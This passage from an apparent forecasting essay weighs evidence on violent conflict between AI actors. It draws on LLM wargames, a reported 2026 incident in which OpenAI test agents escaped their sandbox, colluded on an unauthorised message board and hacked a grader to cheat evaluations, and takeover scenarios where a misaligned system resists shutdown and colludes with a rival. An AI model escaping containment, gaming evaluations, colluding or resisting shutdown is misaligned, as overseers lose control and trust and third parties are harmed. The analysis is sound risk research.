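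The instructions also pushed the models towards force. In one scenario, each side was told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, allies were ready to defect if their leader backed down. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so the deadline may not be the only reason GPT-5.2's behaviour changed. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

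But the rules do not fully explain how the models behaved. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, although one was slowly losing territory. Escalation was advantageous in that game too, but the model did not choose it. Real commanders might also give an AI system instructions as alarming as Payne's, particularly in a crisis, so it is still useful to know how models respond to them.

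#### What the models may have learned from strategists

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, criticise how people have interpreted such studies. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that games between language models produce data only about language models. This is a strong objection to using Payne's results to forecast wars between human leaders. It matters less for forecasting conflicts in which AI systems make the decisions, because those forecasts require data about models.

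Panda and Reddie also suggest that the models escalate because of the published writing they learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials voice their doubts in private. Much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Panda and Reddie admit that nobody knows how models weigh these influences. If they are right, better training material could make models more restrained, but until then a government that asked a model for advice would get advice biased toward escalation.

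### Games about cooperation

Other experiments give the players more to gain from cooperating. In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can exploit a cooperative partner now but may suffer for it later. Across nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished those that cheated, while Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponent. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which was disastrous for them when they faced hostile opponents.

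That last result suggests that competition could remove the most cooperative systems. If companies keep the AI agents that win negotiations and replace those that lose, the remaining agents may be more ruthless than the average model. The tournaments are only weak evidence for this, because the players had two options and exact payoffs, whereas real negotiators can write contracts and walk away.

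The board game Diplomacy comes closer to international politics, since players form alliances and can betray them. Meta's AI system Cicero reached human-level play in 2022. Payne cites this work as evidence of impressive negotiation and a troubling tendency to deceive. But as Rivera and colleagues point out, Cicero's planning came mainly from a separate algorithm, not its language model, so its play is a poor guide to what a general-purpose model would do. A later variant of the game, Welfare Diplomacy, tests cooperation by letting countries do well without conquering each other.

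Agents can also do badly without any hostility. The GovSim agents used up their shared lakes and pastures because they failed to coordinate on using less. That failure would count as conflict in the broad sense, but it gives little evidence of whether the agents would attack anyone.

### From a game to real power

Even a well-designed game may be a poor guide to what a model would do with real power, because it gives the model a part to play. Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. When Gemini played this leader, it reasoned that its "reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait", but it may only have been following the briefing. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. This is good evidence that the models themselves differ, but the roles could still have made all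 of them more aggressive.

The same difficulty arises when a model stands in for a real country. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an exercise in which ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives, in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard. NSI instructed the model to weigh Russia's strategic priorities, its institutions and the risk of escalation on every turn, so its moves depended on NSI's view of Russia as well as on the model.

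Small changes in wording can have surprising effects. Lamparth and colleagues ran their game with and without three orders from the president: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when it received these orders. Longer simulated discussions also tended to produce more aggressive choices. A result that depends on such details may not hold in a real crisis, where nobody controls the wording of every report.

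Models may also realise that they are in a test. Rivera and colleagues told their agents that their actions would have real consequences and never mentioned a simulation, but the countries had names such as Red and Purple. A model that recognises a game may play to win, as people do when they conquer the world in a board game, while one that recognises a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would. These errors work in opposite directions, so a forecaster cannot correct for them by always raising or always lowering the result.

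A model also loses nothing when its cities are destroyed in a game. An AI system with real power could lose its data centres or its principal, which might make it more careful than it is in a game. But Payne suggests that people's reluctance to use nuclear weapons may depend partly on fear, and that AI systems may not share that fear. If so, real stakes would make AI systems more cautious by a smaller amount than they do human leaders.

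### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company during a test. OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download.

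Two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from one unreleased OpenAI research model. Redwood Research (2026) attributes only about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

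The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the program that marked their answers worked, not to harm the company. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026), many of their messages were about passing "impossible" challenges by tricking this program. The attack grew out of that work.

In this incident, the agents cooperated against a third party rather than fighting each other. Each agent could share what it learned without losing anything, so they had nothing to bargain over. The incident is therefore better evidence about whether AI systems will form coalitions than about whether competing coalitions will go to war. It also wasn't violent conflict as defined here, because the agents broke into computers but did not kill anyone or destroy what people depend on.

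Barnett doubted that AI systems would unite against people, partly because developers train different systems separately and give copies different jobs. The incident hardly tests that argument, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model with similar tasks. But he also expected people to notice a growing alliance in time, and the incident is evidence against that. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

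The wargames show that copies of one model do not always cooperate. In Rivera's games, all eight countries ran on the same model and still built up their armed forces. When Claude played Claude in Payne's study, at least one side had used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and one side had won by the seventh. The copies cooperated when they had similar tasks and fought when their instructions made them enemies, so their goals seem to matter more than their common origin.

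Whether AI agents act together affects how a forecaster should count them. A thousand independent agents form almost half a million pairs that could come into conflict. If those agents belong to four groups whose members always act together, only six pairs of groups could. Fights would probably be rarer, but each could be much larger.

It is uncertain how far the incident applies to ordinary use. The agents were running with reduced safeguards in a test that rewarded hacking, and OpenAI claims in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. The outside investigators had six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at data from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the message boards that agents had used since May, or the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. According to SC Media UK, they also used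 AI agents in their analysis, and acknowledge that these agents had worse judgement and were less reliable than human researchers.

Like the models in the wargames, the agents in this incident were being tested, but the company they attacked was real. This weakens one reason not to worry about the wargame results, that models behave badly only in imaginary worlds.

### How much to change an estimate

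Evidence should raise an estimate of the chance of violent conflict only if it is more likely in a future with such conflict than in one without it. Suppose wargame results like Payne's appear in 90% of the futures in which AI actors later fight and in 75% of the futures in which they don't. The results are then 0.90/0.75 = 1.2 times as likely in the violent futures. Seeing them multiplies the odds of conflict by 1.2, so an estimate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, rises to just under 12%.

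Payne's 21 games share the same rules, the same three models and the same two leaders, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 21. Applying the ratio once for each game would therefore overstate the evidence, multiplying the odds by 46 and raising the estimate from 10% to 84%. Repeating the games would reduce the effect of luck but would not correct the scoring.

The figures of 90% and 75% are invented, but a small increase in the estimated risk seems right. It should apply mainly to wars in which AI systems advise commanders or choose the means of fighting, since the wargames imitate those situations. A forecaster who had lowered the estimate, expecting machines to be calmer than people, should also drop most of that reduction. Nothing in these studies supports that expectation, and GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines counts against it.

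The Hugging Face incident justifies a larger change to other estimates. It should raise the estimated chance that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and that copies of one model act together when they do. It should hardly change the estimated chance that systems from rival developers attack each other. In the worked comparison of institutions and alignment, raising the chance of misalignment from 30% to 40% would increase the total risk from 9.0% to 10.0%. The increase would be greater in a forecast that covered only fights between AI systems and people.

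Stronger evidence would come from experiments in which agents from different developers control something they could lose, such as computing time or money, and can either agree on how to divide it or fight over it. If they fought even though fighting left both worse off, forecasters would have good reason to raise their estimate of conflict between AI rivals by much more than current tests justify. If the agents nearly always settled, even with a deadline and alarming instructions, forecasters should lower it.

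## Using written scenarios as evidence

Researchers can only test AI models that already exist. To think about more capable ones, forecasters write scenarios, which are detailed, dated stories of how AI development might go. Several recent scenarios follow rival AI systems through a crisis, and most stop short of war. This is weak evidence that war is unlikely, because the writers choose what happens and often borrow from each other.

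### What a story can show

A scenario can show that each step on a path to conflict could follow from the one before. The writer has to decide who owns the chips, who notices a theft and what a president would do next, and that level of detail makes gaps in the argument hard to hide. Writers can also find out which assumptions matter by changing one and seeing whether the ending changes.

A scenario cannot show how likely its path is. Suppose a scenario has eight steps, each with a 70% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.7^8, or about 6%, although every step is more likely than not given the earlier ones. A ninth step with the same chance would lower it to about 4%.

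Adding detail to a story never makes it more probable, but can make it more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The average answer was 0.14%. A second group estimated the chance of both the suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and the average was 0.47%. The chance that two events both happen can't be higher than the chance that either one happens, but the invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

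War can be much more likely than any single story about it. For example, thirty different stories of war with a 1% chance each would add up to 30%, as long as no two of them could both happen.

### A crisis between superhuman AIs

The most relevant recent example is the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company, OpenBrain, dominates the American AI race. In the newer scenario, two American competitors are only a month behind it. The other main change is that OpenBrain's misaligned system, Agent-4, resists being shut down.

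The close race is a reasonable assumption, since Epoch AI's index put the four leading American developers within three or four months of each other in May 2026. The speed is more debatable, because the crisis goes from the first superhuman AI researcher to a world treaty in about four months.

Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its real goals, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, which it can do because it handles much of the company's cybersecurity. China's leading system, Deep-1, is also misaligned, and expects to fall behind because the United States has more chips. The two systems join forces. Hundreds of thousands of their copies run China's top AI company together, and neither system can seize power without the other.

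The US government then orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a competitor's system that really is aligned, to examine each other. The results are ambiguous, but the president has Agent-4 shut down. By then it has copied itself abroad. It releases its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. It also offers to help governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen countries start using it, and many put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles.

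In one written scenario, an Iranian drone swarm strikes an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates in December 2027. Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further.

Agent-4 and Deep-2, the improved version of Deep-1, had hoped that people would turn on each other. They put their own chance of taking over the world at only 10%. (This is the fictional systems' estimate, not a forecast by the AI Futures Project.) Their chance would fall if they waited, because Elara-3 is about to overtake them, so they offer it a deal. Deep-2 would get 50% of space, Agent-4 would get 25%, and Elara-3 would get the other 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 could also do as it likes with the Earth.

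This is a very good deal for two systems that expect to lose a war nine times out of ten. If the American side valued every part of space equally, it would accept 25% only if war would destroy more than about 72% of what it stood to win. In the scenario, Elara-3 accepts because a war would kill a great many people and because, like the humans it represents, it would rather take a small share than risk everything. That is believable for a war with biological weapons, but a more reckless American government might have refused.

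The three systems design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal, much like the jointly built successor in a value handshake. It also enforces a public arms control treaty, whose signatories outside the US government do not know about the division of space. Consensus-1 needs chips that can run nothing else, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, and hope that less than 5% of the total is hidden. Auditors then use tamper-resistant devices to check whether a server is training AI. This makes the cable cuts unnecessary, and the data centres gradually reopen.

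#### The branch that nobody wrote

The treaty could collapse at any point during that year. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would then try to take over, leading to world war. In an author's note, the scenario's main writer calls both outcomes plausible, finds it hard to say which is more likely, and admits to choosing the peaceful one "in large part because it is more tractable to model". In a reply to a reader, the writer adds that without a deal the two systems would attack at once with drones, biological weapons and disinformation meant to provoke nuclear launches.

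Kokotajlo says that so much upheaval followed by a grand treaty feels a bit too fast and too optimistic. He still takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. He also suggests two other possible endings, one in which the United States keeps racing and wins, and one in which a third world war breaks out.

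A forecaster can assign probabilities to the scenario's possible endings. Suppose that after the drone strike there is a 70% chance of a deal, that 40% of deals collapse into war, and that half of the futures without a deal also end in war. The chance of war after the strike is then 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 43%. These figures are invented, but they fit the scenario at least as well as the near-zero risk its happy ending suggests. If the chance of reaching that point is 5%, this route adds about two percentage points to the total risk.

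Even the peaceful branch includes violent conflict, since Iran and the United States both use force. The scenario gives no death toll. A forecast of some violence would therefore come true in this story, but a forecast of a large war would not.

It also leaves out some obvious dangers. One reader objected that countries would fight over chip factories. The writer agreed that an attack on Taiwan, which makes a large share of the most advanced chips, was plausible, and had considered a separate scenario about it. But the writer expected countries to prefer cyberattacks that damage chips, because bombing factories would cause a much greater backlash.

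### How other stories end

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a committee of officials and company leaders votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The United States and China stockpile drones and missiles on the advice of two misaligned systems. In 2029, to avoid fighting each other, those systems arrange a peace and replace themselves with Consensus-1, which shares their goals. No war occurs, but in mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons and kills almost everyone.

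In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with safer systems. The president at first tries to defeat China instead of compromising, although China is making vague threats of war. Later the aligned American system and its misaligned Chinese rival agree to divide space, again with a Consensus-1 to enforce the terms. Around 2030 the AI systems help overthrow the Chinese government in a bloodless coup.

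Neither ending includes a war. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for any particular result, so its lack of war is some evidence of what they expected rivals to do. They found the second harder to write because they were steering a bad situation towards a good outcome. It mainly shows what they thought it would take for humans to stay in control.

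The same team has since published a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it describes what the team thinks should happen: the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway AI progress, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) covers a report with the same aim, in which several companies in several countries would advance slowly over perhaps a decade. These are recommendations, so they are not evidence that such a deal is likely.

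Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, wrote five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They varied how fast AI improves and how few organisations control it, and gave the scenarios alternative endings. Three of the endings show how different the trouble can be:

- In "Decentralised Mayhem", researchers remove the safeguards from a freely available model, and hackers use it against shops, delivery networks and local governments. The American authorities do billions in collateral damage when they shut down infected servers, but the story mentions no deaths.
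- In "Silicon Blackmail", three American companies control about 85% of the market for advanced AI. They threaten to withdraw their services from the European Union and from American states that regulate them, and they get their way without force.
- In "Licensed Utopia", an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000. The scare brings governments together, and by late 2031 dozens of countries have signed a treaty that provides for inspections.

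Events can make a step in a story more or less credible. In July 2025 it took some imagination to write about AI agents breaking out of their developer's systems and into other people's. A year later OpenAI's agents did so when they attacked Hugging Face, although this happened in a test rather than in a public product, as it did with Nova. The attack makes the first half of "Licensed Utopia" easier to believe, but it is much weaker evidence for the second half, in which rival powers accept inspections.

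#### Losing control without a war

Two older stories contain almost no war. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch returned to the automated economy he had described with Krueger. That economy eventually uses up things that only people need, such as drinking water and oxygen, without any company having to attack anyone. No company slows down, because it would lose business to the others.

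In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described AI systems that become very good at achieving goals people can measure. They might reduce the number of reported crimes, for example, without preventing crime. People gradually lose the ability to steer the world, even though the measurements look good.

Both writers also considered more violent futures. Critch sketched a "flash war" between two countries whose automatic systems retaliate against any attack they detect. One system malfunctions, and everyone dies. Christiano added a second part in which AI systems that seek influence suddenly escape human control, probably during a war between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. If the crisis were a war, it would help cause the loss of control. Someone who finds the gradual stories convincing therefore can't subtract their probability from the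 chance of war, because both could happen in the same future.

| Story | Main actors | Speed | Violence | What triggers the trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, deal holds | Three AI systems, the US, China and over a dozen other states | Months | Drone strike and retaliation | Misalignment |
| AI Futures Project, deal fails | The same | Months | World war | Misalignment, then a treaty nobody can enforce |
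| *AI 2027*, race ending | Two AI systems, the US and China | Months | No war, but an AI later kills almost everyone | Misalignment |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Two AI systems, the US and China | Months | No war, and a bloodless coup | Misalignment on the Chinese side, and an arms race |
| Özcan and colleagues, "Decentralised Mayhem" | Hackers, companies and states | Years | Cyberattacks, with no deaths mentioned | Weak institutions |
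| Özcan and colleagues, "Silicon Blackmail" | Three companies and many governments | Years | None | Weak institutions |
| Özcan and colleagues, "Licensed Utopia" | A few companies, the US, China and other states | Years | None | Misalignment, which institutions then contain |
| Critch, automated economy | Many companies | Years or longer | No war, but people die out | Competition that no institution can stop |
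| Christiano, gradual version | Many AI systems | Years or longer | None needed | Misalignment |

The only scenario in the table with a war between AI actors is the one that nobody wrote out in full. Writers may avoid war because it is hard to model, and that alone could produce this pattern. Suppose half of all plausible crises end in war, but writers finish every peaceful story and only one in five of the war stories. War would then appear in one finished story in six. The choice of scenarios also matters, because the table omits the other two by Özcan and colleagues. Those deal with geopolitical competition and rapid takeoff, where war is a more natural subject.

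Written scenarios could also be biased in the opposite direction, toward violence, because few people write about futures in which rival AIs argue over contracts for thirty years without fighting.

The last column is also unreliable as a count of causes. Kokotajlo and colleagues were interested in misaligned AI, so their stories begin with it. Özcan and colleagues list their assumptions before each story, and one assumption behind "Licensed Utopia" is that AI systems are hard to align. The table therefore can't show whether institutional breakdown or misalignment is the more important cause, because in most rows the writer chose the main cause before the story began.

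### Borrowed turning points

Several of the stories include the same three events. An incident frightens the public: four hospital patients die because of an AI system's faulty software update, someone leaks a memo about Agent-4, or Nova escapes. Someone steals an AI model or tries to, which narrows the leader's advantage. Finally, the rivals need an agreement that none of them can safely break.

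The agreement on these points is less informative than it would be if separate groups had reached them independently. The AI Futures Project's writer acknowledges taking Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland worked on both scenarios. The writer first tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. This slightly supports the idea, although the writer says those problems may reflect a lack of imagination.

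A standard formula shows how much the borrowing matters. If n pieces of evidence have an average correlation of r with one another, they are worth about

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Three stories end with a jointly built enforcer: the two endings of *AI 2027* and the newer scenario. If their correlation is 0.8, which is a guess, they are worth 3/2.6, or about 1.15 independent stories.

The scenarios by Özcan and colleagues are further removed from *AI 2027*, since their treaty relies on human inspectors rather than a new AI. But they appeared three months after it, and the AI Futures Project thanks a "Daan Jujin", apparently Özcan's co-author Daan Juijn, for feedback on its scenario, so the two groups seem to know each other's thinking.

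The claim that AI systems need some enforceable agreement is better supported than the claim that they will build the enforcer themselves. Fearon's work on commitment problems supports the first claim without relying on a story about AI. The second claim comes mostly from one group, and it assumes that AI systems can design a successor whose goals every side can check. Even in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the systems are not entirely confident that they have succeeded.

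The other useful lesson is about timing. The writer notes that the checks on data centres work in the story only because people had invested in them beforehand. If governments had started developing them after the drone strike, they would have had nothing reliable to offer each other during the most dangerous months. A forecaster can track whether real inspectors are able to verify what a large data centre is doing before a crisis makes this urgent.

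### Exercises with human players

In a tabletop exercise, each player pursues the interests of one company, government or AI system, and their choices produce the story. The ending therefore depends less on one writer's expectations, but the organisers still write the rules and choose the starting position.

Kokotajlo's remark that upheaval often leads to a treaty is less independent of the scenarios than it sounds. His team ran tabletop exercises while writing *AI 2027*, and those exercises helped shape the scenario. Participants in later exercises who have read *AI 2027* also already know one possible ending.

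The Intelligence Rising exercise is a better check because most of its published findings could not have come from *AI 2027*. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of its games over four years. In these games, races between AI developers tended to be destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, but these came under strain. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change the whole direction of a game.

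This matches the scenarios fairly well, including the possibility that an agreement fails, which the AI Futures Project's writer chose not to explore. However, the findings describe patterns that the organisers noticed and do not give a rate of war. Even if an exact count showed that 8 out of 40 games ended in war, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 36%, and it would apply to people playing this game, not to governments or AI systems.

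Wargames are especially hard to use for forecasts about AI because of who plays them. When a person plays a misaligned AI system, the result reflects what that person thinks such a system would do. Language models used as players are real AI systems, but they are much less capable than the ones in question.

Human players may also make peace more easily than real actors would. They sit in the same room, can talk whenever they like, and have no parliament or army to persuade. Their treaty only has to last until the game ends, perhaps an hour or two later, while the treaty in the AI Futures Project's scenario has to last most of a year, until the new chips are ready.

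## Combining the evidence into an estimate

Wargames, scenarios and tabletop exercises do not give a rate of war, so existing forecasts are worth checking. No one seems to have published a forecast of violence between AI actors. The closest forecasts cover AI takeovers, world wars or catastrophes of any kind, and their definitions and conditions differ.

### What the published numbers refer to

Barnett roughly estimated a 10% chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within 50 years. That estimate does not cover a war between rival AI systems or a failed uprising. In a later discussion, he called a war between AIs and humans plausible but not the default outcome, and gave a chance above 10% as an example of what he meant by plausible. He gave no time frame for such a war and doubted that it would pit all humans against all AIs.

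Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 researchers to suppose that AI had led to human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to divide 100% among the possible causes. One of the five named scenarios was a war between humans that AI had made worse. Among the 75 who answered, the median probability for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%.

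Respondents gave these figures on the assumption that a catastrophe had happened. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 10%, a figure of 10% for war amounts to a 1% chance of an existential war. The respondents also disagreed widely. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, and the median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey's definition of the war scenario requires deliberate human action, so it excludes a war that misaligned AI systems start among themselves.

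The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked AI experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The catastrophe would not have to involve a war. The median estimate was 62% for AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Respondents most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

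An older study by the same institute covers an event closer to great-power war. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts how likely it is that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5%, according to the Belfer Center.

The most recent forecasts of world war come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts. Its question *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* stood at 22% in early September 2026, down from 25% in June, with about 3,300 forecasters. Mantic's *When will World War Three start?* quotes the rules, which require at least 10 million deaths and count a country as involved only if it suffers or directly causes at least 1,000 deaths in combat.

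A lower threshold gives a very different estimate. Metaculus' *Will a new war or a substantial escalation to a previous war* (2025) lists a 49% chance that fighting between the United States and China kills at least 100 people before 2050. Stevens (2021) posed a similar question about Russia, *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?*, and Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 10% in October 2025.

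The closest forecast to this subject is Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?*. Its median was 10% in late 2024, when only 36 people had answered, and 8% a year later. The forecast is about war between states, so a world war over Taiwan that had nothing to do with AI would count, but a fight between two companies' AI systems that killed 50,000 people would not.

A forecasting question's definitions can also produce odd results. In *When will be the next "Great Power" war?*, Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters for a date. Their median was July 2035, but the official result was 21 April 2024. Hardly anyone would say a great-power war began that day, so the result probably reflects the question's definition of a great power.

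Some published percentages are the share of experts who expect an event, not the probability of the event. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026) reports that 40% of surveyed strategists and foresight experts expect another world war within ten years. If those 40% thought the chance was 60% and everyone else thought it was 10%, the average estimate would be 30%.

Past accuracy is little help in choosing between experts and practised forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions from 2022 and found them about equally accurate. Those questions had answers by mid-2025, so they are a weak test of the ability to forecast as far ahead as 2050.

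### Adjusting a base rate

A forecaster can start from the historical rate of war and multiply it by a factor for AI's effect. Clauset's data imply about a 0.6% chance per year of a war as deadly as the Second World War, or 6% over ten years. If AI makes such wars 1.5 times as frequent, the ten-year chance is 8.6%. Someone who expects AI advisers to correct leaders' misjudgements might use a factor of 0.8 and get 4.7%, while someone who expects preventive attacks and very fast crises might use 4 and get about 22%.

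This method has the advantage of starting from past events. But the factor is a guess, and the result covers only wars between states.

The Metaculus forecast of 22% before 2050, or about 1.1% a year, already allows for AI, since the reasons Metaculus lists for a higher estimate include "AGI/ASI coming soon" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Multiplying that forecast by an AI factor would count AI's effect twice, so this estimate does not start from it.

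The question about the five years after AGI gives some evidence of the factor's size. An 8% chance over five years is about 1.7% a year, roughly 1.6 times the rate for the period up to 2050. This evidence is weak because few people answered, the two forecasts are almost a year apart, and the question's wording may include wars that start before AGI arrives.

### Multiplying conditional steps

The other method breaks a path to war into steps and estimates each one on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Kempkey and colleagues do this for smaller wars that grow into great-power wars. By smaller wars they mean every armed conflict except a war between great powers, including civil wars and wars with armed groups. In slightly simplified form, their formula for direct escalation is

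great-power wars per year = W × I × E × (1 − D).

W is the number of smaller wars a year that could plausibly attract great powers. I is the share of these wars that draw in great powers on opposing sides, and E is the share of those that escalate towards direct confrontation. D is the share of these escalating conflicts that leaders calm. Kempkey and colleagues call the product a probability given a smaller war. But W is a yearly rate, so the product is an expected number of great-power wars per year. Leaving out W gives the risk from a single smaller war.

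Kempkey and colleagues do not fill in the formula with numbers. In an invented example with three such wars a year, I at 30%, E at 10% and D at 90%, the formula gives 0.009 great-power wars a year, or about a 9% chance of one over ten years. If D falls from 90% to 80%, the yearly rate doubles and the ten-year chance rises to about 17%. Raising I by ten points instead would increase the rate by only a third. When leaders usually succeed in calming crises, a small drop in their success rate greatly increases the risk of a great-power war.

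#### What the model says about AI

Kempkey and colleagues judge that advances in AI are likely to raise both I and E, and somewhat likely to lower D. Autonomous weapons might hit a great power's forces by mistake, and fake videos could make it harder for leaders to trust what they hear in a crisis. These likelihoods refer to the direction of each change, not its size, and Kempkey and colleagues say the total effect may be small.

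Fighting through proxies can limit a war. Russia pursued its aims in Ukraine's Donbas region through local forces from 2014 to 2022, and tensions with NATO escalated when it gave up that approach and invaded. AI could also improve early warning and communication between governments.

A separate formula for indirect effects multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis ends in war, and by a factor for the instability that smaller wars cause. A factor of 1 would mean no effect. Smaller wars can raise this factor by breaking alliances, weakening norms and letting countries test weapons. Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that such wars speed up the spread of military AI, citing the lessons from Ukraine that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share with one another. They are much less sure that faster spread makes great-power war more likely, because cheap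 drones in Ukraine seem to have helped defenders more than attackers.

#### What the Cold War zero can show

In the formula, a high enough D cancels a high E, so dozens of Cold War proxy wars could have produced no war between the superpowers even if the pressure to escalate was strong. Kempkey and colleagues believe it was. Their evidence includes a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally, and the adversary escalated anyway in 41% of them. American early-warning systems also produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week.

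The record alone cannot confirm this reading. If there were 40 proxy wars and none escalated, the true chance of escalation per war could still be as high as about 7%. If E, the chance that a war would escalate without leaders stepping in, was 41%, leaders must have calmed at least 83% of the dangerous cases. If E was only 10%, they needed to calm just 28%. Both values fit the record, but the difference matters for AI. Anything that leaves leaders less time to talk is very dangerous if skilled crisis management kept the peace, but matters less if there was little pressure to escalate in the first place.

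The 41% is also a high estimate of E, since an adversary can escalate against an ally without fighting the great power that protects it. The count of zero depends on leaving out the Korean War, where Chinese and American troops fought each other directly. If China was already a great power in 1950, the count is one in 40.

### A worked estimate for ten years of slow takeoff

The same approach works for AI actors once the forecaster has defined the event. This example assumes a slow takeoff lasting ten years. The event is a violent conflict between AI actors that kills at least 1,000 people. AI systems must start the fighting, or competition over AI must be a main cause. The actors can be states, companies or AI systems. The estimate leaves out fights between AI systems and the people trying to control them.

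Let M be the chance that the world stays multipolar for the decade and N the number of serious crises between AI actors if it does. A serious crisis might begin with the theft of a model, the sabotage of a data centre or a rival's expected breakthrough. Let f be the chance that a crisis leads to violence, and u the chance that the two sides then fail to stop it before 1,000 people have died. The chance of the event is

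M × (1 − (1 − f × u)^N).

All the inputs are illustrative:

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Result if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, world stays multipolar | 50% | 70% | 90% | 4.4% to 7.9% |
| N, serious crises in ten years | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2.1% to 11.7% |
| f, a crisis leads to violence | 5% | 15% | 30% | 2.1% to 11.9% |
| u, the sides fail to contain it | 5% | 20% | 60% | 1.6% to 17.3% |
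| **Result with all four inputs** | **0.1%** | **6.1%** | **63%** | |

In the middle case, f × u is 3% per crisis. The chance of at least one such conflict in three crises is 8.7%, and multiplying by 70% gives 6.1%.

The evidence so far only roughly supports these inputs. The leading developers are currently closely matched, which favours a fairly high M. Governments have considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme more often than they have attacked one, which favours a low f between states. The low value of u applies if leaders contain AI crises about as well as they contained Cold War crises, and the high value applies if AI systems act before anyone can intervene.

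Containment, u, affects the result most, partly because it has the widest range, with a high value 12 times the low one. If better evidence narrowed u to between 10% and 30%, the result would vary only from 3.1% to 9.0%, and the number of crises and the chance of violence would matter more. The highest-ranked inputs are the ones the forecaster knows least about, so research on them would improve the forecast most.

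M, the probability that the world stays multipolar, affects the result least, although people argue about it a great deal. Raising it to 100% would increase the middle result only from 6.1% to 8.7%.

The death threshold affects the estimate more than three of the four inputs do. Without it, the question becomes whether any crisis leads to violence, and the middle result rises from 6.1% to 27%.

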